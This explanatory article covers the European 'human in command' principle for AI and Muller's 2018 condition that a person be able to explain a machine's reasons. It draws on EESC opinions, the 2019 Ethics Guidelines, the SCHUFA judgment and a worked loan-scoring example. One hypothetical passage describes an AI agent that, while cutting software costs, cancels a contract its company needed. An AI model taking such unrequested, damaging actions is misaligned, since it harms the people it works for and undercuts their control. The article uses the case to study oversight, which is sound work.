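# Humans "in command" of AI: meaningful human control and the requirement that a person can explain an AI system's reasons

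## Automated decisions, opaque models and kinds of explanation

"Human in command" is a principle of AI policy, developed mainly in Europe, under which people decide whether, when and how to use an AI system and keep control of it. Philosophers and diplomats use a closely related idea, "meaningful human control", in the debate on autonomous weapons. In June 2018, Catelijne Muller of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, proposed adding a stricter condition to the European principle, that a machine should take a decision only if a human can explain the "reasons" for it. How demanding this condition is depends on what "decision" and "explanation" mean, and both words have several meanings in law and in computer science.

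Two EU regulations come up often in this debate: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, which governs the handling of personal data, and the AI Act of 2024. Under Article 288 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2012), a regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state, while a directive binds each state to a result but lets national authorities choose the form and methods. An opinion, such as those the EESC issues, is not binding.

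A small invented case shows most of the difficulties. A lender uses a model that gives every applicant a risk score:

risk = 10 + 20A + 10B + 30AB

A is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if she has held her job for under a year and 0 if she has held it longer. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 50. The last term multiplies A by B, so it adds its 30 points only when both are 1.

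| Missed payment (A) | Job under a year (B) | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | loan |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | loan |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | loan |
| 1 | 1 | 70 | refusal |

One applicant has both a missed payment and a new job. She scores 10 + 20 + 10 + 30 = 70, and the lender turns her down. Real models have far more inputs and, unlike this one, no formula that a person could read.

### Decisions, recommendations and scores

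If the lender's software sends out the refusal by itself, the system has made the decision. If the score appears on a loan officer's screen with advice to refuse, and the officer looks at the file and refuses, the system has made a recommendation and a person has adopted it. A separate company may also calculate the score and sell it to the lender, which acts on it.

Article 3 of the AI Act lists "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" as examples of what an AI system can produce. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) define a prediction as an estimate of an unknown value from known ones, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Under the guidelines, a recommendation can be a possible decision for people to assess, such as a candidate to hire, while a decision is an outcome reached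 without any human intervention. If a company applies a system's recommendations automatically, the Commission counts them as decisions.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses the word more broadly. Its guidance page *Definitions*, now under review after a change in UK law, uses "AI decision" both for decisions a system carries out alone and for those in which a person weighs the model's output with other information and then acts. The loan officer's refusal is therefore an AI decision in the ICO's usage but a human one in the Commission's. The ICO also holds that anyone who would expect an explanation from a human decision-maker should expect one from whoever is accountable for the system.

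That expectation is hardest to meet when one company passes a score to another, as *Case C‑634/21* (2023) showed. In this German dispute before the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), a lender had refused a loan to a woman, named in the judgment only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA predicts a person's behaviour by assigning them to a group of people with comparable characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the group did. When OQ asked for her data, the agency told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and added that its clients made the actual decisions.

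The administrative court in Wiesbaden saw that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score to OQ because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain it to her because it did not have the information. The CJEU held, according to its press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), that scoring is itself an automated decision in so far as clients such as banks give it a determining role in granting credit.

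### Why a model can be opaque

*Justifiability and AI*, by Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, describes opacity as the difficulty, and sometimes the impossibility, of understanding why AI systems make the decisions they do. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three causes of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical knowledge, and the nature of machine learning itself and the scale on which it works.

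SCHUFA kept its weights secret. Presumably somebody at the agency knew them, and an order to disclose them would have let OQ know them too. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, write that companies withhold such information to protect trade secrets and other people's privacy, and to stop applicants from gaming the system.

Disclosure helps an applicant little if she cannot understand what she receives. Even with the loan formula, she has to know that AB means A multiplied by B before she can see why two modest problems together produced such a high score. An adviser could explain this to her in a minute.

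Complexity is harder to cure, and the reason lies in how developers build these models. Older "expert systems" applied large numbers of rules that specialists had supplied. In supervised learning, which the ICO calls the most widely used approach to machine learning, developers start from examples with known answers, such as past loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted". An algorithm then finds patterns that link the inputs to the answers. People choose the data and the method, but nobody writes the resulting rule. The 10, 20, 10 and 30 in the lender's formula could have come out of such a process. (Had the lender's staff written the whole rule themselves, it would probably fall outside the AI Act, since the Commission excludes systems that merely execute rules defined by people. It also excludes some very simple prediction systems.)

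Anyone can read a model with only two inputs, but the internal state of a modern model can consist of millions of interdependent variables, as Wachter and colleagues point out. The model would stay opaque even if a company published all of them. Its own developers can look up any value and still may be unable to explain, in terms a person could follow, why certain inputs led to a certain output. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, told Communications of the ACM in 2018 that the best analogy for a network that has learned to recognise cats may be a "gut instinct". Some systems also keep learning after release, so the same input can later produce a different output, and an earlier explanation may no longer be correct.

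Some learned models are transparent. For example, an algorithm can derive a decision tree from data, and a person can follow the tree's questions one by one to the outcome.

### Explaining the model and explaining the case

The explanation that matters to an applicant is an account of why a system produced a given output. Computer scientists also talk about explaining a whole model. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) calls an explanation of the whole algorithm "global" and an explanation of one decision "local".

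The formula and the cut-off of 50 are a complete global explanation of the lender's model. In words, the lender refuses people who have both a missed payment and a new job, and nobody else. The local explanation for the refused applicant is that she had both, which brought her score to 70.

People can easily draw the wrong general lessons from a local explanation. The missed payment raised her score by 50 points, from 20 to 70. For someone who has been in a job for years, the same missed payment raises the score by only 20 points, from 10 to 30.

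People usually cannot get a full global explanation of an opaque model and have to settle for a local one. Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist at Harvard, told Communications of the ACM that a doctor may need only an explanation that holds for a group of similar patients, without all the outliers that the full model covers. Many local explanations come from a second program that approximates the model. Attribution methods, which divide a result among the inputs, are one example. Babic and colleagues report the criticism that such programs merely provide rationalisations after the fact. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, and a plausible explanation may not be faithful.

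Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, a kind of local explanation that gives the changes that would have led to a different result, without describing the inside of the model. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, and that it would have offered her the loan if she had earned £45,000. In general form, the system returned score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on, and would have returned score p′ if those variables had instead had the values v₁′, v₂′ and so on, with everything else unchanged. Ideally the changes are as small as possible. Wachter and colleagues call this the "closest possible world", a phrase they take from the philosophy of counterfactuals.

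The refused applicant has two such explanations. She would have scored 20 if she had not missed a payment, and 30 if she had held her job for a year. Either score would have got her the loan, and each explanation changes only one fact, so the two are tied under the rule of changing as little as possible. Wachter and colleagues leave open how to measure the distance between possible worlds. They suggest that it is often better to give a person several counterfactuals and to consider which facts she can change. The applicant cannot undo the missed payment, but she can wait until she has held her job for a year.

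Counterfactuals connect the result to facts about the applicant, but she learns little about the rule from them. Suppose a second lender uses the rule risk = 10 + 30A + 30B with the same cut-off. It would also give her a score of 70, and either change would lower her score to 40 and get her the loan. Unlike the first rule, this one has no term for the combination of the two problems, yet both lenders could truthfully send her the same letter.

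How much that matters depends on what she wants to do. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. If she wants to apply again, knowing that a few more months in the job would be enough clearly helps. If she thinks it unfair that a new job should count against her at all, the letter identifies what she could contest but gives her no argument against it.

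### Justification, reasons and causes

The lender would need a justification to answer that complaint, meaning an account of why the decision was right or lawful, whatever process produced it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) follows the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri in distinguishing explaining a decision, which means finding the main factors that led to it, from justifying it, which means showing that it was right and just. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) treat justifications as reasons that aim to make a decision acceptable, and their test is whether the people who receive the decision find it justified. In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue that an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct, and that this does more for fairness, trust and the ability to contest decisions than opening its inner workings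 to scrutiny.

Meeting one of these standards does not guarantee meeting another. A lender may persuade an applicant to accept a mistaken refusal, or fail to convince her of a sound one.

In the loan case, the formula fully explains the refusal but does not justify it. To justify it, the lender would have to show that people with both a missed payment and a new job really do default more often, that 50 is a sensible cutoff, and that the law allows it to use such facts. Similarly, a German provision set out in the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment permits scoring only if a scientifically recognised statistical method can show that the data are relevant to the prediction, though the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the provision was compatible with the GDPR. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) finds the same kind of demand in guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection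 Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The guidelines call for an explanation of which categories of data went into a decision and why those categories are pertinent.

A good explanation can therefore fail to justify a decision. Wachter and colleagues mention someone who believes that another person is more trustworthy for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief but is not evidence for it. Conversely, an officer who does not know how a model reached its result may check the file and find good grounds for the same outcome.

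The star sign is at least that believer's reason. A reason here is something a person takes to count in favour of believing or doing something. She can state it, listen to objections and give it up. *The Case Against Explainability* quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's point that the reason for a decision is typically broader than the decision itself. Stating a reason therefore commits her in other cases too. A loan officer might refuse the applicant because someone who has already fallen behind, and whose job is not yet secure, would struggle if anything went wrong. The next applicant in that position can expect the same treatment, or an explanation of what makes her different.

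The lender's model involves only causes. Two 1s go in, the program multiplies and adds, and 70 comes out. The 30 in the formula may be there because borrowers like her defaulted in the past, but the officer's thought about job security is not part of the calculation.

People still often describe machines by their goals. *Explanatory Publics* (2023) says this appeals to us partly because we know purposes from our own behaviour, so an explanation in terms of purposes makes us feel that we really understand. That feeling is weak evidence that we do. The Commission distinguishes a system's objectives, which may amount to optimising a cost function, from its intended purpose, which the provider sets. The lender's model might have the objective of fitting past repayment records as closely as possible, but it is the lender who wants to avoid bad loans.

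People do not always correctly identify the causes of their own judgements either. Someone who recognises a cat will mention the pointy ears and the tail, but Davis commented in Communications of the ACM that this "doesn't actually explain why you recognized it as a cat". So when a lender writes, "We refused you because you had missed a payment and had only just started your job", the applicant cannot tell from the wording whether the lender is reporting what affected the score, giving an officer's own reason, or defending the refusal as sound.

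## What "in command" has meant in European texts since 2017

"Human in command" entered EU policy in a 2017 EESC opinion, as a principle about who controls AI. The EESC also asked for explainable systems in that opinion, but as a separate matter. Muller linked the two in June 2018. Most bodies that later took up the idea treated them separately again, and some expressly accepted systems that nobody can explain.

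### The opinion of May 2017

The EESC decided in September 2016 to write the opinion on its own initiative, and adopted it on 31 May 2017 by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. Muller, a member of its Workers' Group, prepared the text as rapporteur.

The official Polish version, the EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), recommends a "human-in-command" approach in paragraph 1.6. AI should develop in a responsible, safe and useful way, machines should remain machines, and people should be able to keep control of them at all times. A Dutch version that the committee's internal market section approved on 4 May, the EESC's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2017), says instead that people "will keep" control. This may be only an accident of translation, but the difference matters in practice. A lender that can switch off its scoring program at any time but never looks at what the program does is able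 to keep control but isn't exercising it.

In the EESC's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, Muller used the phrase to mean more than technical control. She said people should be "in command of if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", including which tasks to hand over and how transparent the systems are. It was "up to us", she said, whether AI should provide care or take medical decisions, and whether to accept AI that may endanger safety, privacy or autonomy. "Us" here seems to mean society as a whole. A parliament that forbids automated refusals of credit would be in command in this sense, even if none of its members had ever seen a scoring model.

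The committee did not define "machines remain machines" either, but paragraph 1.12 gives some idea of what it meant. There the EESC opposes any form of legal personality for robots or AI, because this would weaken the preventive effect of liability law and tempt developers and users to take risks at other people's expense. On that view, a person or company is responsible for a machine.

Elsewhere in the opinion, in paragraphs 3.9 to 3.12, the EESC argues that acceptance of AI depends on people being able to understand, check and explain what the systems do, including after the event. It considers this crucial in areas such as police work, mortgage applications and admission to insurance. It observes that many systems are already very hard for users to understand, and increasingly for their makers too, and that neural networks are often "black boxes" for which no mechanism of explanation exists.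 It still calls for transparent and comprehensible systems that people can check and whose operation they can explain afterwards.

Strictly applied, that demand would rule out many neural networks, though the committee did not draw this conclusion. It treated explainability as a quality of the system, much like reliability, and so did not name anyone who should be able to give the explanation. In the same paragraph, it asked for a decision on which decision-making processes may be handed to AI, which may not, and when human intervention should be desirable or compulsory. The committee therefore made two independent demands, one for explainable systems and one for limits on what machines decide.

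"Human-in-command" appears once more, in brackets, in paragraph 3.25, where it has a narrower meaning. The EESC wants workers to help develop the systems that work alongside them and improve what they do, so that the systems are useful and workers keep enough autonomy and control, as well as job satisfaction. The person in command here is an employee, who may have plenty of control over how she uses a system but no say in whether her employer buys it. A workplace can therefore meet the narrow meaning without meeting the wide one.

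### Muller's statement of June 2018

On 7 June 2018 Muller, by then chair of the EESC's permanent study group on AI, spoke about AI ahead of the committee's summit on 18 June. Solal (2018), in *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, reported her remarks for Agence Europe, a Brussels news service. Muller, a former lawyer, wanted two legal concepts in "the texts", though the article does not identify which texts.

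The two concepts were the degree of risk and having a human "in command". Where the risk is high, a human should take the decision, possibly with a machine's help. Otherwise, a machine could decide, but only if a human can explain its "reasons", which requires a human to be "in command".

In this passage Solal puts only "reasons" and "in command" in quotation marks. The rest is the journalist's paraphrase, including the words "able to explain" and the claim that explanation requires command, so it would be unwise to rely much on the exact grammar.

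Even so, the statement goes beyond the 2017 opinion. The opinion called for explainable systems, while the statement requires that a person be able to explain the reasons for a decision, and the machine may not take the decision if nobody can. The opinion also dealt with command and explanation separately, whereas Muller, as reported, made one depend on the other.

A legislator who wanted to turn the explanation condition into law would have to settle a number of points that the report leaves open:

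- How high the risk must be before a person has to decide, and who assesses it. The refusal of a mortgage could fall on either side.
- Whether high-risk decisions need an explanation of the machine's part as well. As reported, the condition applies only when a machine decides. A loan officer who follows a score that she does not understand in a high-risk case would then face a weaker requirement than a machine deciding something trivial.
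- Which human must be able to explain. It could be the developer, an employee of the company using the system, or an outside expert. In the SCHUFA case the lender that refused the loan could not have done it.
- To whom the person owes the explanation, and when. Being able to explain a refusal does not oblige anyone to explain it to the applicant.
- What counts as "reasons". The formula behind a score gives the causes of a refusal, while an applicant who thinks the rule unfair wants a justification.
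- Whether the explanation must cover each decision or only how the system works in general.
- How accurate the explanation has to be. A plausible account that is not faithful to the model might satisfy the wording.

The person who can explain a model may also not be the person in command of it. An outside auditor may be able to explain a model she has no power over, while a manager who can withdraw it may not understand it. If Muller meant that one person must have both the understanding and the power, that is a much stronger demand than either alone, but the article does not go that far.

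Solal reports that Muller thought criminal liability for machines was absurd, because "there will always be a natural person to pursue". This continues the committee's earlier opposition to legal personality for AI. It also suggests that the human in command could be whoever is legally responsible for what the system does, but a prosecutor can pursue someone who cannot explain the system's decision.

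She was also delighted that the Commission had taken the suggestions in her 2017 paper "almost 100% into account" in its AI strategy of 25 April 2018, published six weeks before she spoke. Her remark is not evidence that the Commission accepted the explanation condition.

The committee's own short statement of its position, published in January 2019, also omits the condition that a human can explain the system's reasons. It repeats the 2017 formula that AI should be responsible, safe and useful, and that "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times" (EESC, 2019). According to a note in the paper, all its views come from opinions the committee had adopted, so a remark by one member before a summit would not have qualified.

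### Three modes of oversight in the 2019 Ethics Guidelines

The European Commission had meanwhile appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which included Muller, to write ethics guidelines. According to the Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the group published a first draft in December 2018, consulted on it, and delivered a revised document in March 2019. The *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which are not binding, came out on 8 April 2019.

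One of the guidelines' seven requirements for trustworthy AI is "human agency and oversight". According to the summary in ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*, human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches can provide oversight. The expert group defined each approach.

Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group said is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. Human-in-command means that people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it in any particular situation. They may decide not to use it at all, set how much discretion people have when using it, or make sure that somebody can override its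 decisions.

For the lender with the risk score, human-in-the-loop means that a loan officer reviews every application and can stop a refusal before it goes out. Under a human-on-the-loop arrangement, no officer sees the individual files. Staff test the model before release, monitor its results, and step in if, for example, refusals suddenly double. Human-in-command would concern management's choice to use scoring for small loans but not for mortgages, to let officers depart from the score, or to stop using it.

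This is recognisably Muller's "if, when and how", but the idea's role has changed. For the EESC, human-in-command was the approach to AI as a whole, and it covered society's choices as well as a worker's control over her tools. In the guidelines it is one of several ways of organising oversight, and it is defined by what people are able to do. The expert group added that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

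None of the definitions mentions explanation. The lender's managers could meet the human-in-command definition without anyone being able to work out why a particular applicant scored 70. They would need to know how often the model is wrong, what its errors cost and which groups it refuses more often. These are facts about the model's results, and people can collect them without examining how it works internally.

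The extract from the guidelines in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU High-Level Expert Group on AI calls for transparency & non-discrimination* (2019) lists four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explanation belongs under explicability, separate from human oversight, which belongs under respect for human autonomy.

The expert group asked for decisions to be explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect directly or indirectly. When a system significantly affects someone's life, it should be possible to demand a timely explanation suited to the listener, who may be a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. The group thus said who should receive the explanation, a question the 2018 statement had left open. It accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. In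 such cases it asked for other measures, such as records that let people trace what happened, the possibility of an audit, and openness about what the system can do. The group considered that how much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

When no explanation is available, the guidelines call for other safeguards but still allow the machine to decide, whereas Muller's condition of the year before does not.

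### The EESC's own exception of October 2019

The EESC gave its view of the Commission's plans in *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019), an opinion drafted by Franca Salis-Madinier as rapporteur. The committee adopted it on 30 October 2019 by 198 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. In paragraph 1.7, the committee stresses that trustworthy AI presupposes human control of machines, and cites its 2017 opinion in support. It adds that "AI systems must be explainable or, where this is not possible," citizens and consumers must receive information about the systems' limitations and risks.

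Paragraph 4.1.2 gives deep learning as an example of systems that may be impossible to explain. The exception therefore covers a very large class of systems, the one that had worried the committee most in 2017. As a further safeguard, the same paragraph requires that "in any event" people remain free to decide differently from the AI system.

This is of some use to the loan officer. If she knows that the score is unreliable for people who have recently changed jobs, she can look harder at such a file and overrule the score. The applicant gains less, because she cannot learn from a notice of the model's limitations why she was refused or what she might dispute. And if the refusal goes out automatically, it is unclear who is supposed to be free to decide differently, unless the lender must always provide someone the applicant can turn to.

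In paragraph 4.4.1 the EESC calls explainability key to understanding "not the mechanisms but the underlying logic" of decision-making, and how AI systems influence it. This asks for less than an account of the model's inner workings, and is more useful to most people. The committee is stricter about the workplace. Paragraph 4.6.3 requires systems for managing, evaluating and overseeing workers to be explainable, with known parameters and transparent operation, and makes no exception for cases where explanation is impossible. So a company could apparently use an unexplainable model on its customers with a warning, but not on its staff.

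Paragraph 4.7.1 shows why the committee had become more cautious about what control can achieve. The committee writes that the decisions of machine-learning systems "cannot be explained in simple terms" and that developers regularly update the systems. Oversight may therefore not be enough to establish who is responsible. The EESC wanted rules that assign responsibility to natural persons or legal entities if something goes wrong, and it recommended relying more on trustworthy companies and professionals than on algorithms. Muller had spoken in 2018 of pursuing a natural person, but a legal entity can be a company, which pays the damages whether or not any individual in it understood the system.

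The following year, commenting on the Commission's White Paper on AI, the EESC (2020) urged the Commission to promote "hybrid" systems, which combine learning from data with approaches based on knowledge and reasoning. The White Paper had already acknowledged a need for such systems to improve explainability. If hybrid systems worked well enough, the exception for unexplainable systems would matter less.

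### Command and control at work

The narrower meaning in the 2017 opinion, a worker's control over her own job, developed separately. According to Agence Europe's *EESC calls for safeguards on AI and interaction between human beings* (2018), the committee asked the Commission in October 2018 to define the relations between people and machines in detail in the coming ethics guidelines, so that people would not be subordinate to machines. The EESC position paper of January 2019 adds that the guidelines should cover transparency in systems that employers use to hire workers and assess or control their performance.

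The same month, January 2019, the phrase appeared outside the EU institutions in a report called *Work for a Brighter Future*. The report came from the Global Commission on the Future of Work, set up by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. It called for a "human-in-command" approach to AI that leaves the "final decisions affecting work" to human beings, and for governments to regulate management by algorithm and the monitoring of workers through sensors and similar devices.

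This is stricter than the Ethics Guidelines in one respect: a company cannot comply just by monitoring the system in general, because a human being has to decide each dismissal or promotion. However, it does not require that anyone be able to explain the system's reasons, and a person can take the "final" decision after a program has already excluded most candidates. Suppose an employer receives 500 applications, a program ranks them, and a manager interviews the top ten and hires one. The manager took the final decision, but the program's ranking ruled out the other 490 applicants, and the manager may not know why they ranked where they did. The CJEU addressed a similar problem in the SCHUFA case, where it treated a score as a decision in so far as the bank's action depended on it.

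In June 2020, European employers and unions agreed on their own wording in a framework agreement on digitalisation, which has a chapter on AI and "guaranteeing the human in control principle". The signatories were the European social partners, namely the European Trade Union Confederation and three employers' organisations (BusinessEurope, SMEunited and CEEP). They agreed that human control over machines and AI should be guaranteed in the workplace. The agreement is a commitment between the parties, not a law, and they undertook to have their national member organisations carry it out within three years.

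Under the agreement, the use of AI "needs to be transparent and explicable with effective oversight", and the degree of explicability needed is "dependent on the context, severity and consequences". The social partners evidently shortened this from the Ethics Guidelines, which refer to the severity of the consequences of a wrong output. The agreement lists severity and consequences separately, so it is unclear what either refers to. An employer and a union could easily disagree about how much explanation a program that allocates shifts needs. The employer may argue that nobody loses a job over one bad shift, while the union may respond that a year of bad shifts can make a job impossible to keep.

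The agreement is more specific about recruitment, evaluation, promotion and dismissal. In these areas, employers must provide information about the AI system, and workers affected by a decision can request human intervention or contest the decision. Workers can therefore act for themselves, whereas in most of the other texts they benefit from control that someone else exercises.

### Decisions for humans alone

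Muller was again rapporteur for the EESC's opinion on the Commission's draft of the AI Act, titled *KI-Verordnung* (2021) in its German version. The committee adopted it on 22 September 2021 by 225 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. The committee welcomed the draft but, in line with its "human-in-command" approach, strongly recommended that the Act "provide for certain decisions to remain the prerogative of humans" (summary in the EESC's *Regulation on artificial intelligence*).

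*AI in Europe*, the EESC's press release on the opinion, gives the reasoning behind it. The committee read the draft as assuming that AI can largely replace human decision-making once a system meets the requirements for its level of risk. Muller objected that "not all decisions can be reduced to ones and zeros". She said that many raise moral questions or have serious legal or social consequences, and gave examples from policing, the courts, housing, credit, schooling and employment rules.

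This takes up the first half of her 2018 statement, which requires a human being to make the decision when the risk is high. The second half, the explanation condition, plays no part in it because the objection is not about opacity. If sentencing someone to prison is a matter for a human judge, a program may not do it even if it explains its reasoning completely and faithfully.

The extent of the area reserved for humans is less clear. The committee asked for "certain decisions", and Muller's list of fields is so broad that reserving every decision in them would end much existing automation, including that of small consumer loans. The committee does not seem to have wanted that, since it also asked for a way to challenge decisions "taken solely by an algorithm", which would be pointless if no such decisions were allowed.

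It also wanted to extend the draft's ban on social scoring by public authorities to private organisations, for example when they decide whether to give someone a loan or a mortgage. For Muller, acceptable evaluation becomes social scoring when the information used "is not reasonably relevant or proportionate". This test requires a lender to justify using a particular fact about an applicant.

In a separate opinion on the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI, the EESC (2021) said more generally that "people must remain in control of decision-making" and called for regular audits and testing. The AI Act of 2024 relies on human oversight of high-risk systems, as the legislators did not adopt a general list of decisions that only humans may make.

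The committee returned to the subject of work in an opinion on the quality of employment, adopted in March 2026 with Nicoletta Merlo as rapporteur. In its account of this opinion, the EESC (2026) refers to "the principle of human control" and does not use the words "in command". It holds that AI systems that influence work must be transparent and explainable, and that workers have a right to understand how decisions affecting their careers are made and to challenge them when necessary. It also wants employers to involve workers early, as the 2017 opinion did. Workers are now owed an explanation, whereas Muller asked in 2018 only that some human being be able to give one. But the committee does not make the explanation a condition for letting a machine decide.

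The table sets the wordings side by side.

| Text | Who is in command or control | Of what | Is explanation required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EESC, May 2017 | People in general; the worker, for systems at work | Machines, at all times; the worker's own tasks | Yes, also afterwards, but as a separate demand on systems |
| Muller in Solal, June 2018 | A human being, not further identified | Decisions that a machine takes | Yes. Without a human able to explain the "reasons", the machine may not decide |
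| ILO Global Commission, January 2019 | Human beings | Final decisions affecting work | Not as part of the principle |
| Ethics Guidelines, April 2019 | People overseeing the system | Its overall activity, and when and how to use it | Under a separate principle, as far as possible, with other measures where it is not |
| EESC, October 2019 | People, who stay free to decide differently | Machines | Yes, or else information on limits and risks; no such exception for systems that manage workers |
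| Social partners, June 2020 | Humans in the workplace | Machines and AI at work | Yes, to a degree that depends on "context, severity and consequences" |
| EESC, September 2021 | Humans | Certain decisions, which machines may not take | Not as part of this demand |
| EESC, March 2026 | Humans, with workers involved early | AI at work | Yes, and workers may challenge decisions |

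## A human who can explain the system's reasons: the requirement and the arguments about it

Muller's condition, as Solal reported it, leaves open who must explain what, to whom, when and how accurately. With those five points as blanks, it reads:

A machine may make a decision only if some person P can explain X to an audience Q, at time T, with accuracy F.

The table fills in the blanks in three ways, from lenient to strict.

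| | Weak version | Middle version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains | Anyone, such as the developer | Someone at the organisation that uses the system | The official responsible for the decision |
| To whom | A regulator or court | The person affected, if she asks | The official herself, then the person affected |
| What | What the model generally responds to | Why this case came out as it did | Why it came out as it did, and why that is right |
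| When | At any time | After the decision | Before the decision takes effect |
| How truthful | Correct about the model's usual behaviour | Faithful about the main factors | Faithful about every factor that could have changed the result |

Under the weak version, a bank that refuses 10,000 applicants a year only has to explain its model. Under the middle version, it must be able to explain any of the 10,000 refusals, but it only has to work out the explanations that applicants ask for. Under the strong version, somebody has to work out all 10,000 explanations beforehand. If an official does that and lets through only the results she finds right, the machine is hardly making the decision. The strong version therefore comes close to banning machine decisions, except where people can approve the possible results in advance.

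### Four cases

The lender from the earlier example can meet all three versions of the requirement. It scores applicants on two yes-or-no facts, a missed payment (A) and a new job (B), and refuses anyone who scores above 50. Only applicants with both score that high. The lender meets the weak version by showing the formula to a regulator, and the middle version by telling the refused applicant that she had both problems. A letter that mentioned only the missed payment would be inadequate, because she would have got the loan if that had been her only problem. For the strong version, an official must also justify the refusal. The official can do this once for all applicants, because the formula allows only four kinds. With 30 yes-or-no facts there would be 2³⁰ kinds, more than a billion, and nobody could approve them one by one.

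*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins 2019) describes a harder case, a program that sorts photographs of moles into malignant and benign better than dermatologists do but gives no reasons. Its developers can describe the training pictures and the error rates, but they may be able to say little more about what the program responds to than that the picture resembled other pictures of malignant moles. Robbins rejects answers of this kind as explanations, and if he is right, the program fails even the weak version of the requirement. It fails the middle version too. Some programs can produce a heat map of the parts of an image that contributed most to the result, but the map doesn't show what about those parts mattered.

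Robbins would still allow the program. Doctors find it hard to say what a malignant mole looks like, and a positive result leads only to a biopsy. A doctor can then explain the diagnosis from the tissue, without mentioning the program. So whether the program meets the requirement depends on whether one counts the referral or the diagnosis as the decision. But a patient whose cancer the program misses gets no biopsy, and if no doctor has looked at the mole, nobody can explain why she was sent home.

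Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a program that carries out a task through a long series of actions, to reduce spending on software. The agent reads contracts, searches the web and writes to suppliers, and after 400 steps it cancels a contract that the company needed. Even with a log of every step, people may not know why the agent took them. If an explanation had to cover all 400 steps, and the explanation of each step had an independent 99% chance of being correct, the whole explanation would have a 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%, chance of being correct.

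Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, point out that most explanations of human action give just one or a few reasons that matter in the context. They think the same can work for a program that uses far more information than a person would. For an agent that manages contracts, the useful explanation might be that at step 37 it treated a renewal date as an expiry date. Finding step 37 may take days, but a company could do it after a serious complaint, so the middle version of the requirement could therefore work for agents. Under the strong version, the company would have to stop the agent before every action that counts as a decision. It would have to decide beforehand which actions count; presumably cancelling a contract does and reading one does not.

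The last case is an official who makes up a reason. A loan officer receives a score of 70 from an opaque model and has to give the applicant a reason, so she writes that the applicant's income is too unsteady. The weak version does not apply to her letter, because somebody else can explain the model. The letter is unacceptable under the middle and strong versions, because unsteady income may not have affected the score. If the law required only a plausible account, the letter would be acceptable.

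If the loan officer would still have refused the loan at a score of 40 because of what she saw in the file, the refusal and the reason are her own. If she would have granted it, the score determined the decision and her stated reason did not. An auditor might find out which is true by checking whether she grants loans to other applicants whose income is just as unsteady but whose scores are low.

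### The argument from responsibility

In *Explanation and agency*, Jongepier and Keymolen observe that writers on explainable AI have paid much less attention to why systems should be explainable than to what explanations are. One common answer appeals to responsibility:

1. Someone must answer for the decision.
2. To answer for a decision is to give the reasons for it.
3. Nobody can give reasons to which they have no access.
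4. The reasons for the decision are the system's reasons.
5. So some human must have access to the system's reasons.

People tend to leave the fourth step out, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

Baum and colleagues defend a version of this argument in detail. They start from what Matthias in 2004 called a "responsibility gap", where a system causes harm and nobody can properly be held responsible. In their example, a fully automated hiring program ranks April, a Black woman, last because of her race and gender. If Herbert, the human resources manager, had rejected her for that reason, she could have blamed him, but no person excluded her.

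They give two reasons for wanting somebody to blame. A manager who can expect blame will take more care, and April has a claim to justice. They compare her with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster, who has nobody to be angry with. It seems wrong to put April in the same position when so many people helped build and run the program that harmed her.

Baum and colleagues argue that the developers or buyers of a program can't always be blamed for the harm it causes. With so many contributors, it can be hard to find anyone in particular who is at fault. The harmful result may also have been unforeseeable, even after thorough testing. And the program may be the least biased one that anybody could have built, in which case its makers did nothing wrong, although it still treats a few people unfairly. They conclude that a human in the loop often has to make the final decision, except when the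 stakes are very low, as with film recommendations, and in some cases of extreme time pressure, such as a self-driving car in an emergency.

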